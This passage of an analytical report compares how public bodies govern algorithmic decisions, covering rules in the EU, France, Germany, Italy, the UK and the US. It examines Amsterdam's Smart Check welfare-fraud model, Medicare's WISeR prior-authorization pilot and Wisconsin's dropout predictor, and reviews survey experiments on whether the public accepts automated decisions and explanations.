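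These duties are not yet in force. They were due in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect that July postponed them, *The National Law Review* reported. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include most of those that matter to public bodies, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, public bodies in the EU remain subject to data protection law, including the ruling on German credit scores, and to national rules such as those of France, Germany and Italy.

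Even when it applies in full, the Act will not cover programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people, so it would not have applied to Robodebt or to the calculation of Johnson's benefit. General administrative law does cover such programs, which is a good reason not to rely on AI legislation alone.

None of these rules sets a numerical limit on how often a system may give different answers to the same case, and none expressly requires an agency to look for equally accurate models that would have decided differently.

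| Jurisdiction and rule | Trigger | What is forbidden | What is required |
|---|---|---|---|
| France: 2018 ruling and data protection law | An algorithm is the sole basis of an individual decision | Self-revising rules without the agency's control and validation; sensitive data; algorithms whose workings are secret | Notice, a detailed explanation and an appeal that does not rest on the algorithm alone |
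| Germany: section 35a, since 2017 | A fully automated decision outside tax and social security | Full automation where there is discretion or a margin of judgement | Legislation that permits automation; attention to relevant facts the program would miss |
| Italy: Council of State rulings and Law 132 of 2025 | An algorithm makes or supports an administrative decision | Leaving the final measure to the machine | Reasoning that the person can know and understand; a responsible official |
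| UK: Article 22C, since February 2026 | A significant decision using personal data, without meaningful human involvement | Deciding without the safeguards | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention and a way to contest the result |
| UK: *Tameside* duty | A public authority's decision, including, on Huq's argument, one that relies on AI | Deciding after inquiries that no reasonable authority would think sufficient | Reasonable inquiry, which may extend to the tool's reliability |
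| US: Administrative Procedure Act | A court reviews a federal agency's action | Arbitrary or capricious action | Reasons that connect the evidence to the choice, and a complete record |
| US: OMB memorandum M-25-21, April 2025 | AI output is the principal basis for a high-impact decision or action | Continued use without the safeguards, unless the agency grants a waiver | Testing, impact assessment, monitoring, trained staff, human oversight and appeals |
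| EU: AI Act, from December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for regulated products | A high-risk use of AI | Using a high-risk system that does not meet the Act's standards | Accuracy, consistent performance, human oversight, logs and a rights assessment by public bodies |

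## What public-sector pilots have shown

The case for letting agencies experiment with AI depends on governments learning from limited use and stopping if the results are bad. Amsterdam stopped a pilot in 2023 and disclosed enough about the system for outsiders to check what went wrong. The US government is running a far larger pilot in Medicare, its health insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Wisconsin's schools have used a prediction system long enough to assess whether it has helped anyone.

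### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and passes suspicious ones to investigators. They can ask for bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or visit her home unannounced, and her payments may be delayed in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would replace the caseworker in choosing which applications to investigate. The city wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them justified. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025) describes the project, which Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* investigated together.

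Amsterdam officials were careful because the Dutch government had resigned in 2021 after a scandal in which nearly 35,000 parents were wrongly accused of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of an algorithm. The city chose a glass-box model, whose workings people can inspect. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and the number of addresses on file, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. The city also assessed the effects on privacy and human rights and consulted outside experts.

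The model could not refuse anyone. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether a flagged application needed investigating, another investigated it and a third made the decision. Staff also had training on the danger of trusting the model too much.

The Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates, told the city in March 2022 to stop the project. It argued that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, too few to justify processing everyone's data in this way. In response, the developers removed age and some other variables but continued their work. Elected city councillors learned about the pilot only in the month it was due to begin.

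### A bias that changed direction

The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. They then ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports found that people without Dutch citizenship were 30 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged than citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one.

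Whether this counted as bias depended on the measure. The first model wrongly flagged 17.7 per cent of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7 per cent of Dutch ones. Among the people it flagged, however, it was wrong more often about the Dutch (39.6 per cent) than about the others (33.3 per cent). The city chose the first measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

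The city also measured bias in its caseworkers' decisions, which agencies rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers were also biased, but in the opposite direction, wrongly selecting women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones. Among cases that had not, they did the reverse. The gap between the two nationality groups almost disappeared. However, the model still wrongly flagged men more often than women, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. Internal tests suggested the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers.

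In mid-2023 the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications. Women were now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than foreigners.

| Who or what selected the applications | Wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women; Dutch nationals |
| First model, in tests | Men; non-Dutch and non-Western nationals |
| Corrected model, in tests | Men; full-time parents |
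| Corrected model, in the live pilot | Women; Dutch nationals; people with children |

The model also increased the number of investigations, and Lighthouse found that it was barely better than the old process at choosing applications that deserved one. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people, so the model flagged too many. Lighthouse thinks the city could have fixed this by raising the score at which the model flagged someone. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Being able to read the model did not help anyone foresee the reversal, because its rule shows how each fact affects the score but not who will apply next summer or which applicants will have made mistakes.

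Chance may account for some of the gap between women and men. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 200 people, a 22 per cent gap would mean that it wrongly flagged 110 women and 90 men. A model that treated the sexes identically would produce a gap at least that large about 13 per cent of the time. The difference by nationality, which Lighthouse calls substantial, may be less likely to be due to chance.

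The city's own conclusions were more favourable. Its research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, says the evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The sources disagree about whether there was a comparison group. The Pulitzer Center reports that a human reviewed the same applications alongside the model, while Lighthouse reports that the model completely replaced the old process, leaving the city with nothing to compare it with. The register entry supports Lighthouse, since it describes staff checking the model's flags and not making a separate selection. If Lighthouse is right, any claim that the model beat caseworkers during the pilot compares applications from different periods.

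### Why the city stopped

Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, announced in November 2023 that he was ending the project. The team had wanted about another year to test and improve the model. He refused because the city could not be sure of preventing discrimination, and the city council agreed the following April.

No trial could have provided that certainty. A larger one could have shown that any gap between men and women was probably small, but it could not have ruled out every gap between every pair of groups. The caseworkers would have failed the same test, and the city went back to using them. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, was uneasy that the city had resumed a process with its own biases. Amsterdam promised a report on those biases but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

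The pilot still did much of what defenders of experiments hope for, because live use contradicted the encouraging tests and a named official acted on the result before the system spread. But stopping was unusually easy. The pilot had already reached its planned end, and the city had built the model itself and still had its caseworkers. The city estimated the cost at about €535,000, including €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte, so it had no huge investment to defend. After the childcare scandal, continuing was also politically riskier than stopping.

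### Medicare's WISeR model

In the past, traditional Medicare rarely required prior authorization, meaning approval before a doctor provides a treatment. That changed on 1 January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, when the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began a six-year pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR. It covers treatments that CMS considers prone to fraud or waste, such as steroid injections for back pain. Six private companies review the requests, and CMS encourages them to use AI.

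*U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office, describes the procedure. A doctor can ask for approval before treating a patient, and if the company refuses, Medicare will not pay for the treatment. She can instead treat the patient without asking, but the company will then review the claim before Medicare pays it. Either kind of refusal can be appealed through Medicare's ordinary process. CMS requires a human clinician to review every denial.

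The companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves when they refuse a request. They lose that share if the patient wins on appeal, but keep it if nobody appeals a wrongful refusal. CMS reduces the pay of companies whose decisions are late or inaccurate, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found that the reduction was only 5 to 10 per cent. If pay is otherwise proportional to savings, a company that increased its savings by more than about 11 per cent through careless refusals would earn more even after the largest reduction, since 1.11 × 0.9 is about 1.

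EFF learned this by suing CMS in March 2026 for records, including any tests of the software's accuracy or bias. It published about 1,000 pages in September and more than 800 in October (Cohen and Guariglia 2026, *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment*). The records show a chaotic start. Companies were supposed to answer within 72 hours, but one request waited 83 days. Together, two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in three months. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the company responsible for Ohio, told CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready.

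CMS noticed some of this. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes letters in which CMS told New Jersey's contractor that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter and questioned the pattern of refusals in Washington. CMS demanded a plan from Innovaccer to correct its problems and threatened to withhold payment. Two of the companies replied that they had resolved most of their problems. CMS also postponed two of the treatments in April to allow more preparation, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*.

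Patients had to wait while the companies caught up. Urgent approvals at the University of Washington's medical system went from taking one day to taking 15 to 20, and almost 100 patients were waiting for steroid injections, according to figures published by the office of Senator Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington. Cantwell is a critic of the programme and the figures cover only one hospital system, but CMS's own letters make long delays quite believable.

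### What the first results can tell

The best evidence on WISeR's effects comes from outside researchers, who used electronic health records to compare Medicare patients in the six states with those elsewhere, from two years before the launch to six months after it. University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* summarises the results, which appeared in the medical journal *JAMA* in October 2026. Steroid injections for back pain fell by 15 per cent relative to the trend in other states, and the other treatments by about 20 per cent. The new requirement probably caused the fall, because use did not change significantly for treatments that CMS had planned to include but never did.

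Injections were about 21 per cent below trend in the first three months and 9 per cent below in the next three. Doctors may have learned how to get requests approved, or the companies may have fixed their worst problems. The other treatments recovered less, from 21 to 18 per cent below trend.

The researchers could not tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary, which is the most important question about the pilot. CMS set it up under a law allowing experiments that cut spending while preserving or improving the quality of care. A drop in treatment suggests that spending fell, but it does not show whether patients avoided useless injections or went without ones they needed.

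The results also don't isolate the effect of AI. Requiring doctors to ask permission would probably reduce treatment even if people reviewed every request by hand, because some doctors would not bother to ask. To measure AI's effect, CMS would need to have people review a random share of the requests without it. CMS could measure unpredictability more directly by giving all six companies the same few hundred old requests, with names removed, and counting how often their answers differed. Submitting the same requests again a month later would show how often each company's answers changed, and neither test would delay anyone's treatment.

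Congress has not yet settled whether WISeR should continue. GAO concluded in May 2026 that CMS should have submitted the programme to Congress before it took effect, which let opponents seek a vote on repeal. In July the Senate voted 46 to 50 along party lines against taking up the repeal proposal. A Republican-led House committee had already approved a ban on funding WISeR, but that bill stalled. Opponents will soon have another opportunity, because the temporary spending law that has kept the programme running expires on 11 December 2026. A CMS planning document from June 2025 lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances among the services it might add later. Mistakes about those services could do much more harm than a delayed injection.

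### Accurate predictions in Wisconsin

A system can make good predictions for years without anyone knowing whether they help. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System predicts which pupils are unlikely to finish high school on time, so that schools can support them. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system using nearly a decade of data and found that it was good at ranking pupils by risk. The system may have raised graduation rates by a few per cent, but the study could not rule out zero effect.

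Their explanation is that the risk of dropping out depends heavily on a pupil's school and district. If so, the state could do about as well by directing help to the schools with the most dropouts as by scoring each child. A pilot that measured only accuracy would have made the system look successful. Measuring its effect on graduation would have required comparing pupils who got extra help because of their scores with similar pupils who did not, and waiting for them to reach graduation age.

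Wisconsin used its system statewide, not in a limited trial, so the researchers had to find a comparison afterwards. The case is still useful to consider alongside the two pilots because it shows what can happen when an agency does not plan how to judge the benefit.

| | Smart Check | WISeR | Wisconsin's dropout predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated measure of success | Fewer investigations, more of them justified, and less bias | Lower spending with no loss of quality | More pupils graduating |
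| Comparison group | Caseworkers in earlier tests; disputed for the live pilot | Other states, but no test of AI against human reviewers | Constructed by researchers afterwards |
| Published results | The model and detailed figures, partly through a records request | Use of treatments, by outside researchers; internal records, through a lawsuit | An independent study after nearly a decade |
| Protection for participants | A first test without consequences; staff checks before any decision | Clinicians review refusals; appeals | Scores meant to bring help, not penalties |
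| Decision to stop or continue | Stopped in 2023 | Still running; repeal attempt failed | Used for years without clear evidence of benefit |

Amsterdam comes closest to meeting all five conditions. WISeR could allow a better comparison because it covers far more people and leaves most of the country unchanged, but its protections depend heavily on patients appealing. Its companies also have a financial interest in refusing requests, whereas Amsterdam's officials received no bonus based on how many people they flagged.

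Three cases are too few to show how often governments stop bad pilots. They suggest that publishing results is not enough, because in Amsterdam someone also had the authority and the motive to act on them. Until someone measures whether WISeR left patients better or worse off, critics can cite the delays, and supporters the drop in treatment, as evidence for their side.

### What a pilot misses

Pilots are good at exposing problems that appear quickly and affect many people. Amsterdam's pilot flagged too many applicants within months, and WISeR's backlogs appeared within weeks. Pilots also show how people respond to a system. If doctors are learning to write requests that get approved, CMS could only have found this out by putting the system into use.

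Pilots can easily miss predictive multiplicity, because an agency usually tries only one model. Amsterdam had two versions trained on the same investigations, and it gave Lighthouse the results of both, broken down by group. But group totals do not show how many applicants one version would have flagged and the other cleared. The city could have counted them by running both versions on the same files, without investigating anyone else.

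Rare errors are harder to find. If a serious error affects 0.19 per cent of claims, or about one in 530, there is still a 5 per cent chance that a trial of 1,600 claims contains no example of it (0.9981¹⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At that rate, an agency that decided 100,000 claims a year would make about 190 such errors. A larger trial would help, and so would deliberately testing unusual cases, such as people with several part-time jobs or a recent change of name.

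Some harms appear only after a pilot ends. A patient who goes without an injection may recover, or may need surgery two years later. A pupil who gets a misleading score at twelve will not reach graduation age for several years, and by then the school may be using a different model. An agency can keep tracking participants after a pilot ends, but it has to decide to do so at the start, while it still has their records and a comparison group that has not been through the system.

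## What the public accepts

An agency can learn from a pilot how often a system makes mistakes, but it cannot tell from error rates whether people accept the decisions. Survey researchers have studied acceptance for years, and their results depend heavily on how they ask.

*Why do citizens support algorithmic government?* (Sidhu, Magistro and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 17,000 people in 16 OECD countries. Respondents considered eight reasons for government to use algorithms, such as spending public money better or keeping officials' biases out of decisions. On average they accepted 4.44 of the eight, and 55.6 per cent accepted more than half. That share ranged from 44.3 per cent in France to 67.2 per cent in Italy. People on the right tended to prefer reasons about efficiency, and people on the left reasons about fairness.

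Sidhu and colleagues also cite a 2019 survey in several European countries, in which 64 per cent of respondents said they would feel uneasy if computers made decisions about them and would prefer humans to decide, while 16 per cent preferred algorithms. The two results are compatible, because someone can understand why a government would use an algorithm and still not want to be judged by one.

### Accuracy against explanation

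*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated how important it was for an accurate AI system to be explainable, and the average was about 3.7 on a scale where 3 meant "moderately important" and 5 "extremely important". The rating hardly changed when the system's accuracy varied between 60 and 90 per cent.

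In the largest study, 1,344 Americans then had to choose by moving a slider between an AI system that was completely accurate but unexplainable and one that was completely explainable but "not at all accurate". They did this for five uses, including allocating vaccines, hiring staff and giving out standby seats on flights. On average, they favoured accuracy.

That preference was weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the published figures, the average was about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, so a large minority probably leaned towards explanation. The slider also made explanation look bad by pairing it with a system that is always wrong. Raising the stakes or making the resource scarcer pushed people further towards accuracy, but by less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

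People may answer differently once they have had time to think. In a citizens' jury, a group chosen to resemble the population hears from experts and deliberates before it votes. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two such juries, held in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. Each had 18 members and lasted five days. The jurors chose among three systems for each of four tasks.

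| System | Stroke diagnosis | Kidney matching | Hiring | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate than human experts, fully explained | 0% | 3% | 19% | 42% |
| As accurate as experts, partly explained | 14% | 6% | 56% | 36% |
| More accurate than experts, almost no explanation | 86% | 92% | 25% | 22% |

The jurors thought a patient mainly needs the right diagnosis or a kidney her body will not reject. In hiring, they doubted there was always one best candidate for a system to find, and they wanted rejected applicants to learn how to improve. In criminal justice, they worried that the data were biased and thought an explanation would help people notice the bias.

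These votes do not divide neatly between government and business, since the National Health Service would have run both medical systems, yet the jurors treated criminal justice, another public function, more like private hiring. The numbers are small, though, and the Manchester jury split evenly among the three hiring systems. The witnesses may also have influenced the result. Jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney, but in the hiring and criminal justice cases they heard from people who would use the systems, not from people the systems would judge.

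Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that a law entitling everyone to an explanation in all circumstances might go against people's preferences and interests. The votes do not fully support this. Although 33 of the 36 jurors chose the more accurate but unexplained system for kidney transplants, 13 said it was at least fairly important for a patient to get an explanation. A person can prefer the more accurate system and still want whatever explanation is possible.

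No jury considered benefit claims, but the jurors' reasons for wanting explanations in hiring and criminal justice seem to apply there too, because a refused claimant may need to correct a record or change something before she applies again.

### Visas and parking permits

Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, asked directly about government decisions. In a conjoint experiment in December 2019, they showed 2,143 people in Britain five pairs of systems for deciding work visa applications and asked them to choose one from each pair. The systems' features varied randomly and independently, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature changed a system's chance of being chosen.

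| Feature of the visa system | Change in its chance of being chosen, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 99% accurate instead of 80% | +18 |
| 90% accurate instead of 80% | +8 |
| An official makes 75% of the decision instead of none | +4 |
| No information available about the algorithm | −3 |
| A private company developed the algorithm, not the government | −5 |
| No appeal | −9 |
| Costs £1,000 per application instead of £10 | −20 |

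Removing the right to appeal reduced support about as much as cutting accuracy from 90 to 80 per cent. The right to appeal also mattered more to people than having an official make most of the decision. Human involvement did little to make up for a system's other faults, such as low accuracy. These participants seem to have put more faith in being able to challenge the result than in having an official in the process, which is what many laws rely on.

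The sizes of these effects depend on the options the researchers offered. Going from 80 to 99 per cent accuracy removes 19 of every 20 errors, while "information" meant only that details of the algorithm were available on request. A letter explaining the person's own case might have mattered much more. An official making 75 per cent of a decision is also hard to picture, which may have weakened the effect of human involvement. And every option used AI, so the experiment shows which AI system people preferred but not whether they wanted one.

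Most participants would never need a British visa, so Horvath and colleagues also asked about residents' parking permits. For these permits, removing the option to appeal lowered support for a system by 11 or 12 points. When council officials had wide discretion, people showed no clear preference for an official making most of the decision. German law generally reserves discretionary decisions for humans, but these participants may have worried about how an official would use that discretion.

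### Reasons, including empty ones

For *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) had 4,250 people in Germany read official letters about a refugee's request to move, a daycare place and a university application. Some letters carried an official's signature, and others stated that the decision was fully automated. The reasons given also varied at random. One letter refused a child a daycare place without saying why, while another explained that the centres her mother had chosen were full. Participants rated the fairness of each decision from 1 to 7.

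When the letter gave no reason, automated decisions scored about 0.6 points lower than officials' decisions. Giving a specific reason raised the score by about 1.2 points for automated decisions and about 0.8 for officials' decisions, which reduced the gap to about 0.2. An automated decision with a specific reason therefore scored about 0.6 points higher than an official's decision with none. For these participants, getting a specific reason mattered at least as much as who made the decision.

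However, a reason that explained nothing also raised the score. Some letters said only that the decision was based on "the applicable regulations", which should be true of every official decision. That sentence added 0.4 points for decisions by officials and 0.3 for automated decisions.

Other experiments have found that explanations increase trust. In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested reactions to a refused visa and to a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explaining the decision increased trust more than giving people access to the algorithm did, but the effects were not consistent across the two cases. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025) repeated the study. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists the outcome as mixed, because explanations again increased trust but this time access mattered too.

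Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, found that any form of explanation increased trust. They suggest that people may respond to the effort to explain, whatever the explanation contains. Boulu-Reshef and Louafi (2026), in *Explaining Algorithms*, added plain-language explanations to descriptions of six systems, some public and some private. The explanations made people in France, Germany and Italy modestly more willing to let the systems decide, mainly by making them feel more favourable towards the systems and less by changing their beliefs about them.

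Given these results, an agency should be cautious about judging its explanations by how much people trust them. A claimant may trust a refusal letter more because it sounds considerate, even if it contains nothing she could dispute. A better test would be to give people letters containing a known mistake and count how many find it.

People also want more transparency from an algorithm than from a human making the same decision. *The Human Black-Box* reports three experiments, each with about 200 people, in which the difference was between 0.3 and 0.9 points on a seven-point scale. Participants wanted transparency from humans too, and the average rating for humans was above the midpoint in all three experiments.

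### After an unfair decision

Few of these participants had a personal stake in the decisions. Horvath and colleagues asked people to choose a system before anyone had applied, and the German participants read letters addressed to strangers. Someone who has just lost her income may care less than they did about a system's average accuracy and more about why it refused her.

Treyger, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm*, came closer to this by asking Americans about problematic decisions on employment and unemployment. People judged an algorithm more harshly than a human for the same decision. They were more likely to see the algorithm as error-prone and hard to understand, but did not consistently rate it as more or less biased. Those who had encountered more algorithmic decisions, especially ones they considered unfair, were more sceptical of algorithms in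 general.

Respondents were also slightly more likely to say they would take legal action against an algorithm's decision than against a human's. This suggests that automation would not discourage people from complaining, but saying in a survey that you would sue is much easier than suing. The Arkansas claimants and the Houston teachers needed lawyers or a union to bring their cases.

The people most affected by a system may also disagree with the majority. Sidhu and colleagues found less support for algorithmic government among people on low incomes, who are more likely to need benefits. Suppose that a tenth of the population claims a benefit, and that 20 per cent of claimants and 60 per cent of everyone else accept an automated system that assesses claims. A national poll would show 56 per cent support, although four in five claimants reject the system. In Amsterdam, the advisory council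 of benefit recipients and their advocates opposed Smart Check.

### Questions the experiments left out

None of these experiments compared people's reactions to the same decision made by an agency and by a company. Horvath and colleagues came closest, but they varied who developed the algorithm, and the government made the decision every time. The five-point penalty for a private developer suggests that people are wary of companies' involvement in public decisions, but it does not show that they would hold an agency to a stricter standard than a bank.

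The juries and the visa experiment took place in 2019, before most people had used a chatbot. The main experiments also described systems by their accuracy, cost or explanations, but not by how consistent their answers were. Someone who accepts a system that is 95 per cent accurate might object if she learned that a second run could reverse the decision to refuse her application. Researchers could test this with a conjoint experiment that also varies how often the same file gets the same answer and whether an agency or a company decides.

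### Whether acceptance makes a decision legitimate

Henning and Langenbach cite a long line of research which found that people are more likely to obey the law and cooperate with officials when they think the procedures are fair. Horvath and colleagues add that people who lack confidence in a procedure may not use the service at all. A lawful and accurate system could therefore fail because eligible people stop applying.

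Some writers treat public acceptance as part of what makes government's use of AI legitimate. Sidhu and colleagues assume that governments should need citizens' consent to use algorithms widely in decisions. Andrews (2022), in *A Trust Framework for Government Use of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the "ultimate test" is to ask people what would make their relationship with a particular agency trustworthy. On this view, government acts on the public's behalf and with its consent, so officials may not assume that people trust them.

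Even so, Andrews does not think popularity is enough. The framework requires an agency to trace each decision to its legal authority and to let people appeal. Andrews also considers it contrary to the rule of law that machine-learning systems can give different outputs for the same inputs. This objection is too broad, because a fixed model can give the same output every time, but it is a serious one for a language model that does not, and public support would not resolve it.

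Others judge legitimacy by what people can do about power rather than how they feel about it. In *Beyond Transparency*, the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk argues that opaque systems weaken democratic accountability and that explanations should help the public scrutinise power. The German letter citing "the applicable regulations" made the decision seem fairer but did not help the public scrutinise power. Lazar's account also implies that public approval does not establish legitimacy, because a poll cannot show that an official had the authority to decide.

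The second view is more convincing on individual rights. Robodebt would have been unlawful even if most Australians had liked it. A majority can ask its legislature to change the law, but until the law changes, the majority's approval does not cancel what a claimant is owed.

The case for following public opinion is stronger on questions that the law leaves open, such as how much accuracy a health service should give up for a clearer explanation. These are partly choices between values, and engineers have no special authority to make them. An agency that consults the public should report claimants' answers separately, and include claimants it has refused.
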